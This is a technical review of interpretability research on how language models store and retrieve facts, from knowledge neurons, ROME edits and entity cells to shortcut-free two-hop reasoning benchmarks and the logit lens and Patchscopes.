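Suppose a researcher claims that certain components hold the fact (Scarlett Johansson, birth year, 1984). There are three criteria to test:

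- Necessity: the researcher switches the components off, usually by setting their output to zero. The model should no longer answer "1984".
- Sufficiency: the researcher replaces her name in the prompt with meaningless letters, then gives the components the values they had on the original prompt. The answer "1984" should return.
- Specificity: neither intervention should change much else. The model should still know Johansson's nationality and other people's birth years.

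Necessity and specificity are each easy to meet alone. Switching off an entire layer will probably remove the birth year along with much else, while switching off a component that does nothing leaves other facts intact but doesn't remove the birth year either. Components that hold the fact may still fail the necessity test because other components can compensate when they are switched off, which is known as the hydra effect.

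### The MLP as a memory

Most of these tests concern MLPs, because researchers can describe an MLP as a memory with many entries. Leaving out constant terms, its output for a hidden state x is

MLP(x) = Σ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each entry i is called a neuron. Its key kᵢ comes from the MLP's first matrix and its value vᵢ from the second, and φ is the non-linear function applied between the two matrices. The more closely x matches the key, the more of the value the MLP adds to the residual stream. If one neuron's key matched "Scarlett Johansson" and its value made "1984" more likely, that neuron would hold her birth year. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as a hidden state has numbers, so a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers would have 16,384 neurons in each layer.

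Any MLP of this type fits the formula, whatever it has learned, so the formula is not evidence that MLPs store facts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) adds the testable conjecture that each key captures a pattern in the text and its value represents the words that tend to follow it. The patterns need not be facts, since some keys respond to shallow features, such as phrases about periods of time that end with "a".

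### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) went further and proposed that a few neurons express a particular fact. To find them, the researchers give each neuron a score for its effect on the answer. Let P(w) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is w, and let w̄ be its usual activation. The score adds up how fast the probability changes as the activation rises from zero to w̄:

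α = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(γw̄) dγ = P(w̄) − P(0)

In this form, the score equals the probability lost by switching off that one neuron, so it is a necessity test.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps of the search. For each prompt, researchers keep the neurons that score at least 20% of the maximum. They then select the neurons that meet this threshold in at least 70% of the prompts. If this doesn't leave two to five neurons, they adjust the 70% threshold until it does, so the small number of neurons is partly a result of the search settings.

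Suppressing the selected neurons in BERT made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The researchers acknowledged that they had tested only fill-in-the-blank prompts and had hardly explored how the neurons interact.

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Agreement between "those" and "horses" is not a fact about the world, so the method evidently detects more than factual knowledge. They also found that suppressing knowledge neurons shifted probabilities but had little effect on which answer the model gave, and that the neurons responded partly to superficial cues such as which words often occur together. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

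The grammar result alone does not support that conclusion, because the same memory could hold both grammar and facts. The small effect on answers is a more serious problem, because a model that still gives the right answer without its supposed knowledge neurons does not need them to recall the fact.

### Rewriting one fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues treat an MLP's whole second matrix as the memory, instead of looking for individual neurons. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes this matrix in one layer so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. To make a model complete "Scarlett Johansson was born in the year" with "1990", a researcher would take three steps:

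1. Find the key k*, which represents Johansson. This is the list of neuron activations at the last token of her name, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before it.
2. Find the new value v*. An optimisation searches for an MLP output at that token that leads the model to answer "1990", while keeping its predictions for "Scarlett Johansson is a" close to what they were.
3. Change the matrix so that k* produces v*, with as little effect as possible on everything else it stores.

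If W is the original matrix, K contains the existing keys and V their values, the new matrix Ŵ has to

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*

The constraint inserts the new fact, and the minimisation protects the old ones. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C = KKᵀ describes how the keys usually vary, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, known as a rank-one matrix. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, as required. For any other key k, the output changes by

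s × (v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Another actress whose key gives s = 0.05 would receive 5% of the change made for Johansson, so the edit is specific only to the extent that the model gives different people different keys.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts. The first two columns show how often the edited model gave the false object a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often it still gave the true object the higher probability for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

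| Method | Prompt used for the edit | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only one of these methods that reliably changed the fact while leaving facts about similar subjects mostly unchanged. Editing knowledge neurons hardly worked, although that method was developed for BERT and may work less well on GPT-2. The measure is lenient because an edit succeeds if the model rates the new object as more likely than the old one, even if its top answer is something else.

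One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, but it now wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit included nothing about a vaccine, and Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible details that are likely to be false.

Niu and colleagues ran two more tests. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. An edit about toothache should also apply to "tooth pain". Edits made with ROME failed both tests. The first failure is weak evidence against stored facts, because the reversal curse also affects facts learned in ordinary training, and Meng and colleagues say that changing both directions takes two edits. The synonym failure is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that an edit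 can change the model's output for particular words but not for others with the same meaning.

### Why tracing does not identify the best layer to edit

On average, ROME worked best where causal tracing had found the largest effects, at the last token of the name in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLPs there store facts. However, the best place to edit and the place with the largest tracing effect can match on average over thousands of facts even if they differ for each individual fact.

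*Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports a comparison for 652 individual facts that GPT-J answered correctly. For many of them, the trace peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing. The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success as

(P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

Edits at layer 6, the default for ROME, worked slightly worse for facts with a strong trace there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

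These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the trace to explain. But when the researchers tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and the trace still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The trace added only about 3 points even when they made the task resemble causal tracing by adding noise to the name and editing the model to give the true answer anyway.

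This result refutes the assumption that the trace of a fact shows where best to edit it, at least for the two models tested, the larger of which has 6 billion parameters. The traces could still be accurate measurements of where hidden states carry information about the answer. The researchers conclude that where a model carries this information and where best to edit the fact are different questions.

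The mismatch also doesn't prove that the original fact is spread across many layers. ROME optimises v* until the rest of the model produces the new answer, so the edit may override what other layers contribute. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so.

### Different components for different question formats

A model may also use different parameters for the same fact depending on how someone asks about it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested this with formats such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

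Researchers first examined 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from successive stages of its training. They tested 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments, each in six formats with ten wordings. They counted a fact as having "emerged" in a format once the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for chance, exceeded 0.6, and the model as competent in that format once at least 25% of the facts had emerged.

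If all formats draw on one shared store, a fact that has emerged in one format should be available in any other format in which the model is competent. Let E(f, t) be the training step at which fact f emerges in format t. The prediction is

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, any other format), E(t))

where E(t) is the step at which the model becomes competent in format t. OLMo-3-7B became competent at multiple choice after about 99,000 steps. If it could already complete "The capital city of France is" by step 80,000, it should have been able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000.

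Of 1,031 testable pairs of a fact and a format, 47.9% missed this deadline, compared with 50.3% of pairs for the 32-billion-parameter version. The researchers excluded cases where the model could no longer recall the fact in any other format by the deadline, or was no longer competent in the format being tested.

However, the deadline is strict. When a model first counts as competent in a format, it may still fail on as many as three quarters of the facts in that format, perhaps because it is still learning the format. Many facts could therefore miss the deadline even with a shared store. A second test avoids this problem by modelling the log-probability of each answer as the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format. In the final model, this sum could not explain 23% of the variation, which came from particular combinations of fact and format. That supports the researchers' view,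 though a shared store could also produce this variation if some facts are harder to express in certain formats.

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the components behind each pair in OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models. For a given pair, they trained a mask m, a list with a 0 for every MLP neuron or attention head to select and a 1 for every other. Training minimises

L(m) = L_nec + L_suff + L_spec + β L_spar

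The first three terms correspond to the three criteria, and the last keeps the selection small:

- L_nec = (p_removed − chance)², where p_removed is the probability of the correct answer with the selected components switched off. Chance is 0 for open questions, 0.25 for multiple choice with four options and 0.5 for true-or-false statements.
- L_suff = (p_restored − p_original)². To measure p_restored, the researchers replace the subject's name with letters such as "xx" and insert the selected components' original activations.
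- L_spec penalises any effect of these interventions on other facts in the same format, or on the same fact in other formats.
- L_spar is the share of components selected, and its weight β is 10 in most experiments.

For multiple-choice questions and true-or-false statements, an extra term rewards masks that make the model choose a wrong answer, so that the search does not simply destroy the model's ability to use the format.

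The researchers trained the masks for each fact one format at a time, in random order, excluding components already selected for an earlier format. This tests whether completely separate sets exist, but it also prevents any overlap, so the researchers repeated the search without the exclusion. The new sets worked about as well, and on average only 5% of the neurons selected for either of two formats were in both sets. Random sets from the same layers would overlap by 0.4%, so the formats may share a small core of neurons.

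In a representative case, the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected components reduced accuracy on the target pair of fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. When the prompt lacked the country's name, inserting the components' activations restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. The researchers measured these effects on wordings they had not used to train the masks that selected the components. Results for the other models and relations were similar, including two tests on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Two-hop questions counted as separate formats, so a model may use different components for a fact when it is one hop of a longer question.

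Elhelo and colleagues argue that a shared store with a separate mechanism for each format could not explain why a model can lose a fact in one format and keep it in the others. Damage to the store should affect the fact in every format, while damage to a format's mechanism should affect every fact in that format. But this argument assumes that the store has no redundancy. If a model adds up many partial signals, as Chughtai and colleagues found, a search over all its neurons might find a few whose removal changes the answer for only one fact in one format. The sufficiency test has a similar weakness, because the restored components may relay the answer without storing it. The experiment shows that this selective loss can happen, but it is weaker evidence for a separate copy of the fact in each format. The models also had to answer every fact well in all formats, so the results may not apply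 to obscure facts.

The researchers also tested whether writing out its reasoning helps a model compensate for switched-off components. On questions about landmarks, switching off a pair's own components reduced the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's direct answers by 20% to 72%, but by 12% to 30% when the model wrote a chain of thought first. They then switched off the components for whichever other format reduced accuracy the most. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% for answers after a chain of thought. They infer that written reasoning uses components tied to several formats.

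The recovery fits this explanation well. The second result is less convincing because the masks were trained to leave direct answers in other formats intact, but not to preserve written reasoning. A chain of thought of up to 200 tokens also gives the damage more chances to cause a mistake.

### Single neurons for people and places

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person, place or thing whatever the prompt asks about it. They ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. After standardising the activations against general prompts, they ranked the neurons by

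S = (average activation)² / standard deviation

so that a neuron scores highly if it responds both strongly and consistently. They did this for 200 popular entities in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of entities.

To test whether the model needs a neuron, the researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by a factor as low as −3. When they did this to the neuron for Barack Obama, the model's recall score for him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this test. However, multiplying by −3 makes a neuron push the model in the opposite direction, three times as strongly as usual. This is much harsher than switching the neuron off, so it does not prove that the model needs the neuron.

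To test whether one cell was enough to recall facts about an entity, they replaced the entity's name with "X", set the hidden state at that position to an average over many entities, and activated the entity's cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell. They chose the activation strength that worked best for each entity, up to 200 times the usual difference from the average, and acknowledge that this may inflate the results.

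The cell for Barack Obama usually responded to misspellings of his name too, and the cell for Paris usually responded to the city's name in several scripts, which suggests that these cells represent more than a particular spelling. But the researchers list one cell for both Japan and the Empire of Japan, and another for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Since they measured activations at the last token, some cells may respond mainly to the last word of a name.

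Results were much weaker outside the Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities. Qwen3-8B also had candidate cells in its early layers, but the evidence that they affect recall was weaker. In OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also harmed recall of the control entity.

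Suppressing the entity cell for Obama affects many facts about him at once, so the cell fails the specificity test for any one of them. Even a perfect entity cell would therefore not hold a fact such as his birthplace. Yona and colleagues describe these cells as access points to knowledge that may be spread through the rest of the model.

### Local or distributed storage

Entity cells are the best evidence for localisation, but they localise the recognition of a name, and mainly in one family of models. ROME can change a fact by editing one matrix, which also seems to support local storage. But the edit works at almost any layer, which suggests that a small edit can control an answer without replacing the only copy of the fact.

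Elhelo and colleagues found small sets of components that are local in the sense that removing a few neurons can disable one fact in one format. However, the same fact can have several such sets, which supports distributed storage, as do the redundant retrieval paths that Hochman and colleagues found. These findings are compatible if a model uses a few early neurons to recognise a name and then many later ones to retrieve facts about it.

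Nobody has yet counted how many separate sets of components can supply the same fact. Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating their search within one format, each time excluding the components already found. Finding more sets that meet all three criteria would be strong evidence of redundant storage, while finding only one set would make the case for local storage much stronger than it is now.

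## Writing two-hop questions that cannot be answered by a shortcut

A correct answer to a two-hop question is good evidence that a model combined two stored facts only if the model had no easier way to find the answer. Much of the work in building a two-hop test is therefore removing questions that a model could answer by a shortcut.

### The compositionality gap

Early tests counted failures. Khandelwal and Pavlick express the compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues first described, as a share of the questions whose single hops the model knows:

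gap = (both hops correct, two-hop question wrong) / (both hops correct)

They compared models on four tasks with 100 examples each, such as naming the capital of the country where a national park lies. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion). In OLMo 2, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. Each increase in size reduced the gap less than the one before, and the gap did not shrink between Llama's 70-billion-parameter model and the 405-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions.

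Models that write out their reasoning had a smaller gap. It was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which answers directly, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. A model that can write down the bridge entity doesn't have to keep it in its hidden states, so the remaining failures probably have other causes. Some may come from the scoring, which required an exact match.

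A model with a gap of 39% gives the right answer in the other 61% of cases, but it may not have combined facts in all of them. Some of Khandelwal and Pavlick's examples are easy to answer without combining facts. One asks for the headquarters of the company that makes the Toyota Alphard. The bridge entity is Toyota and the answer is the Japanese city of Toyota, so a model can answer by copying a word from the question.

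### Shortcuts from the subject and from the relation

A subject–object shortcut leads directly from the head entity to the answer. Another of Khandelwal and Pavlick's examples is a question about the capital of the country where the Taq-i Kisra stands. The bridge entity is Iraq, but this ruined palace is close to Baghdad, and texts about it often mention the city. A model could learn to associate the two names without using the fact that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq. The answer to a similar question about Mount Rainier National Park is "Washington, D.C.", and the park is in the state of Washington. A model could begin its answer with "Washington" because it associates the park with the state, without using the fact that Washington, D.C. is the country's capital.

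A model takes a relation–object shortcut when it gets a likely answer from the wording of the question, whatever the head entity is. It could use either shortcut on the Olympics question about Scarlett Johansson, since her name and the wording each suggest the United States.

Changing the second relation gives a better question: who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? The answer is the Czech poet Jaroslav Seifert. Few writers would have a reason to mention an American actress and a Czech poet together, and a model has no good default guess because nobody has won this prize twice. But a web page that lists the events and births of 1984 might name them both, so choosing relations carefully is not enough to rule out a shortcut.

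### How SOCRATES filters its questions

Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a test set along these lines in 2024 and called it SOCRATES, short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning". Some of their filters apply to every model, while others depend on how a particular model answers:

1. They choose pairs of relations for which the head entity and the answer are unlikely to appear together, and for which neither the name nor the wording gives the answer away.
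2. They search a collection of about 4.8 billion documents and remove a question if its head entity and answer entity occur in the same document.
3. They ask each model the two single-hop questions and keep only the two-hop questions for which it knows both facts.
4. They ask the two-hop question again without the head entity and exclude cases in which the model can still guess the answer.
5. They exclude responses in which the model writes out the intermediate step before answering, because these do not test latent reasoning.

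The document search, the most distinctive step, uses a proxy corpus in place of the actual training text because most developers do not disclose what they trained their models on. Two names that never appear together in the corpus's 4.8 billion documents may still appear together in a model's private training data. The search can also miss documents that use another form of a name, a problem that affects LUMOS too.

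In another respect, the filter is stricter than necessary. Two names can occur in the same long document without the model learning any connection between them, so some of the removed questions were probably sound. Removing sound questions does less harm than leaving in bad ones, but it tends to skew the test toward less famous people, because famous people's names occur in documents with so many others.

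The filter also cannot remove indirect associations. Suppose a model has learned that a person is a physicist from Vienna, and the question is who founded that person's university. Even if the person and the founder never appear in the same document, the model could improve its odds by guessing founders of Austrian universities, without identifying the bridge entity, which is the university. Removing the person's name from the question would not expose this either, because the guess depends on the name. Researchers can rule out such associations more fully by training a model on invented facts, but then they are no longer testing what it learned in ordinary training.

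### Calculating latent composability

This procedure measures latent composability, the share of two-hop questions the model answers correctly without written steps. The share counts only questions that remain after the exclusions and for which the model answers both single-fact questions correctly. The following counts are invented.

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Two-hop questions asked | 1,000 |
| Both single facts known | 800 |
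| Two-hop question also answered correctly | 240 |
| Correct answers excluded as guessable or unusable | 100 |
| Correct answers left | 140 |
| Questions left with both facts known | 700 |

latent composability = 140 / 700 = 20%

Without the exclusions, the score would be 240 / 800 = 30%. The compositionality gap is 560 / 800 = 70%, which adds up to 100% with this uncorrected score but not with latent composability.

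The calculation excludes the 200 questions for which the model was missing one or both facts. If it included them, training the model on more facts would look like an improvement in reasoning.

Excluding questions removes them from both the numerator and the denominator. This treats them as missing data, as if the model would have combined the facts in 20% of them too. If it combined the facts in all 100, the true rate would be the original 30%. If it guessed on all 100 and would otherwise have failed, the rate would be 140 / 800 = 17.5%. The 20% score is therefore an estimate for the questions that pass the filters, and it is accurate for the excluded questions only if they are equally hard.

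### What SOCRATES found in 2024

Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 41 models, including the best available at the time. The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best scores were over 80% when it was a country but only about 6% when it was a year. The models did much better on the same questions when they could write out a chain of thought, so they evidently could use the facts together.

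The difference between countries and years may depend on when a model retrieves the fact. Geva and colleagues found that attributes of a subject accumulate at the last token of its name, and a person's country is probably among the attributes that a model uses most often. A birth year matters in far fewer contexts. If the model retrieves it only in a late layer, or only when a prompt asks for it directly, there may be no layers left for the second hop. The amount of information can't easily explain the difference, because picking one of about 200 countries takes between 7 and 8 bits, the same as picking a year from the past two centuries.

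Yang, Kassner and colleagues found some support for this with Patchscopes, which makes a model put the content of a hidden state into words. The bridge entity appeared in the hidden states more often for question types with higher latent composability. This is a correlation across question types, so it doesn't prove that the models used the bridge entity to answer.

They also tested versions of OLMo, an open model, saved at successive stages of its training, and found that it learned to combine facts latently during training. Its developers had not trained it specifically to do this, so learning to predict ordinary text was apparently enough, at least for some types of question.

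Without the filters against shortcuts, the measured ability was about three times as high, compared with one and a half times in the invented example. This is a good reason to distrust older results on two-hop questions, many of which came from tests without such filters. It also means that a rise in scores from one test to another could come entirely from weaker filters.

### Numbers as bridge entities

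Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, later tested newer models with questions that chain facts through numbers. For example, a question might ask which US state was the Nth to join the Union, where N is the atomic number of krypton. Krypton's atomic number is 36, and the 36th state was Nevada. Asking for that state's capital adds a third hop and changes the answer to Carson City.

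Numbers can connect unrelated subjects, so the two ends of a numerical chain seldom appear together, though they can by coincidence. For example, iron has the atomic number 26, and Michigan, which is known for its iron mines, was the 26th state to join the US. A model asked which state's place in that order matches iron's atomic number could answer from the association between iron and Michigan alone, so researchers need to check numerical chains too.

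Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions and 18% of his three-hop questions correctly. These scores rose to 60% and 34% when he added filler tokens (text without useful content) between the question and the answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%. On four-hop questions, the models he tested did no better than chance, or hardly better.

Gemini's results may overstate its latent reasoning. Users cannot switch off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to work around it. If the model sometimes reasoned in text that the interface did not return, the scores would count that written reasoning as latent. A researcher could rule this out only by running the model directly, but Google does not release its parameters.

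### How filler tokens help

Greenblatt's filler was a count from 1 to 300. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same kind of effect in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with published parameters. They put dots, numbers or letters after each question and gave the models five worked examples in the same format. Neither model was specially trained to reason before answering, so the kind of hidden reasoning suspected in Gemini is not a plausible explanation.

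| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two recalled numbers | 21.1% | 24.1% | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Last letter of an unnamed entity | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Only the letter task is a two-hop question in the strict sense. One example asks for the last letter in the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, so the model has to recall "Chandigarh" and then give "h". There are at most 26 possible answers, some much more common than others, so part of the 61% could come from guessing. The score is therefore not comparable with accuracies on questions whose answers are names. The increase is more informative, since guessing alone should work equally well with or without dots.

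The largest improvement was on equations such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21", where the prompt supplies all the information. Filler therefore seems to help with calculation in general as well as with stored facts. DeepSeek's accuracy at adding a given number to a single recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death, also rose from 54% to about 72%.

Filler tokens give a model more positions to compute at, but no more layers. At the filler positions, the model can attend to the question and collect intermediate results, which it can then use when it answers. This fits another finding by Brauer and colleagues, that filler placed before the question did not help, because the model has not yet read the question at those positions.

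Dots, ordered numbers and the ordered alphabet helped about equally as filler, while scrambled sequences helped about ten percentage points less in the task with one recalled fact. Very long filler eventually lowered accuracy. Qwen 3 with 480 billion parameters improved only from 43% to 47% on the letter task and not at all on addition. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit when they replaced a chain of thought with dots in earlier commercial models.

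Greenblatt found that repeating the question several times also helps. This may work because a model processes text from left to right. When it first processes "Scarlett Johansson" in "Who won the Nobel Prize in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?", it has not reached the word "born", which shows that her birth year is needed. In the second copy, her name comes after the entire first copy of the question, so the model can retrieve the year there.

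Both methods complicate the rule that a test should exclude written reasoning. A filter that looks for the bridge entity in the output will accept a row of dots, which is correct if the aim is to exclude written steps. But the model has done more computation than it could in a direct answer. Brauer and colleagues also instructed Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, to write its own filler instead of reasoning in words. It did so in 71% of attempts, and its accuracy on the equations in those attempts rose from 28.7% to as much as 45.8%. Researchers who report results on latent reasoning should therefore state whether the model answered immediately or after extra tokens.

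### Longer chains from memory and from the prompt

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models on chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, with reasoning switched off. They built the chains from 30 relations that have a single answer, such as "director" or "birth year", and kept 200 chains of each length. One two-hop question is about the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. As in SOCRATES, they counted a chain for a model only if the model answered each single-hop question in the chain correctly.

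Three large models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions correctly from memory. On questions with four or more hops, none scored above 12%. Accuracy fell faster than it would if each extra hop had the same chance of success. At 64% per extra hop, a model should answer about 26% of four-hop questions, which have three extra hops (0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.26). Later hops may be harder because each hop leaves fewer layers for the next.

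The same models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. The researchers replaced every entity's name with an invented one, so that stored knowledge could not help, and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations. All three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. When they fail to answer from memory, it is therefore unlikely to be because they misunderstand two-hop questions. They seem to have difficulty when they must retrieve the facts from their parameters and combine them in one pass.

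At six hops, accuracy with invented names fell to between 4% and 29%. Using the real names raised it to between 36% and 71%. Detkov and colleagues attribute this to the models combining the prompt with their memory, which is plausible. But real names also make shortcuts possible again. If a chain begins with a French film and the other chains in the prompt do not, a French answer is a good guess that the model can make without following the chain.

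Their controls for the questions from memory are weaker than those in SOCRATES. They removed a chain if Wikidata directly links any two entities that are not neighbours in the chain, or if a later entity appears in the name of an earlier one. The second rule would remove the question about the Toyota Alphard. The first would probably remove the Olympics question, since Wikidata lists Johansson as a citizen of the United States. But the rules do not cover names that occur together in ordinary text. A film page may well give the director's year of birth, even though Wikidata does not link the film to that year directly. Detkov and colleagues also chose popular entities, whose names appear alongside many others, and they do not report asking the questions without the head entity.

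The chance of guessing correctly can also change with the number of hops. In another part of their study, they gave models a random network of 50 to 60 points in the prompt and asked for one point exactly two or three steps from a given start. The best-known models in the test succeeded between 9% and 40% of the time at two steps, and between 12% and 24% at three. In a network of this size and density, roughly a quarter of all points are three steps from the start, so even 24%, which could look like a modest ability to follow three links, is no better than picking a point at random.

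The low scores at four hops are not a fixed limit for language models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has answered some handwritten questions of four or more hops without using any reported reasoning tokens, though not consistently. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost all attempts at the same questions. The set had only about two dozen questions, and they did not go through the filters used in SOCRATES.

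### Why the scores are not comparable

The 6% score from 2024 covers only two-hop questions with a year as the bridge entity, so the difference between it and the 60% in Greenblatt's test is not a measure of how much models improved. The same generation of models scored over 80% when the bridge was a country. Greenblatt's bridges are numbers, such as atomic numbers, which may be more like years but are still different from birth years. In the *Jaws* question, the bridge is a person, Steven Spielberg, and the year is the answer. It may be much easier for a model to give a year as the answer than to use one as the bridge.

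The tests also differ in their filters. SOCRATES removes questions by checking billions of documents, ImplicitHop does so by checking links in a database, and Greenblatt relies mainly on how he constructs his chains. Filler tokens also raised the best scores in his test. Dropping the controls in SOCRATES tripled the measured ability, so scores could differ this much between tests even for the same models.

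Even within one test, limiting each model's questions to those whose facts it knows can distort comparisons between models. Suppose model A knows both facts for 400 questions, all about famous people, and answers 40% of them correctly. Model B knows the facts for the same 400 questions and for 400 more about obscure people. It answers 50% of the first group correctly and 20% of the second, which is 280 out of 800, or 35%. Model B scores lower overall even though it is more accurate on the 400 questions that both models were tested on. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting scores for the questions whose facts all the models know.

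Comparing models over time requires testing old and new ones on the same questions. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of tasks. They prevented the models from writing reasoning before their answers and estimated how long each task takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. They then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This length has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days) and was about three minutes for GPT-5.5.

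This is good evidence that models can do more without written reasoning than they used to, but the tasks test more than combining facts. They include mathematics, programming and some simple recall questions, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not reflect reasoning alone. They had measured human times for only some of the tasks and used another language model's estimates for many others. The time a person takes is also a poor guide to the number of hops. Someone who knows all the facts might answer a four-hop question in well under a minute but could take three minutes to do a long multiplication, which has no hops.

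## Looking for the bridge entity in hidden states

If a model answers a two-hop question by recalling one fact and then the other, its hidden states should contain the bridge entity at some point before the answer. Researchers have looked for it mainly with the logit lens and Patchscopes, which both turn a hidden state into words. Unlike a probe, neither needs training data or a fixed list of possible answers.

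Yang and colleagues use the unfinished sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" as an example. The head entity is the song, the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother, Lula.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an earlier hidden state:

p(l) = softmax(LayerNorm(h(l)) W)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and LayerNorm rescales it as the model would before its output layer. W is the output layer's matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. To look for Stevie Wonder, a researcher applies this formula to the hidden states at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checks the probability of "Stevie" after each layer.

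This probability will often be low even if the model has identified the singer, because the output layer predicts the next word, which here is "is". Researchers therefore compare the probability with its value on a similar prompt, instead of expecting "Stevie" to be the top prediction.

The logit lens also reads only one token at a time. Even if "Stevie" has a high probability, it could refer to Stevie Nicks, and if the tokenizer splits the name into "Ste" and "vie", the first piece could also begin "Stephen".

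The logit lens often gives unreadable results in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) attributes such problems to representational drift, meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently. With some models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions.

### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, let the model describe a hidden state in its own words. For the sentence about "Superstition", the method takes four steps:

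1. Run the model on the sentence, called the source prompt, and save the hidden state at the last token of "Superstition" after, say, layer 8.
2. Write a second prompt, called the target prompt. It lists a few names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Run the model on the target prompt, but at a chosen layer replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
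4. Let the model continue the text. If it writes "Stevie Wonder: Stevie Wonder is an American singer", the researcher counts the bridge entity as decodable after layer 8.

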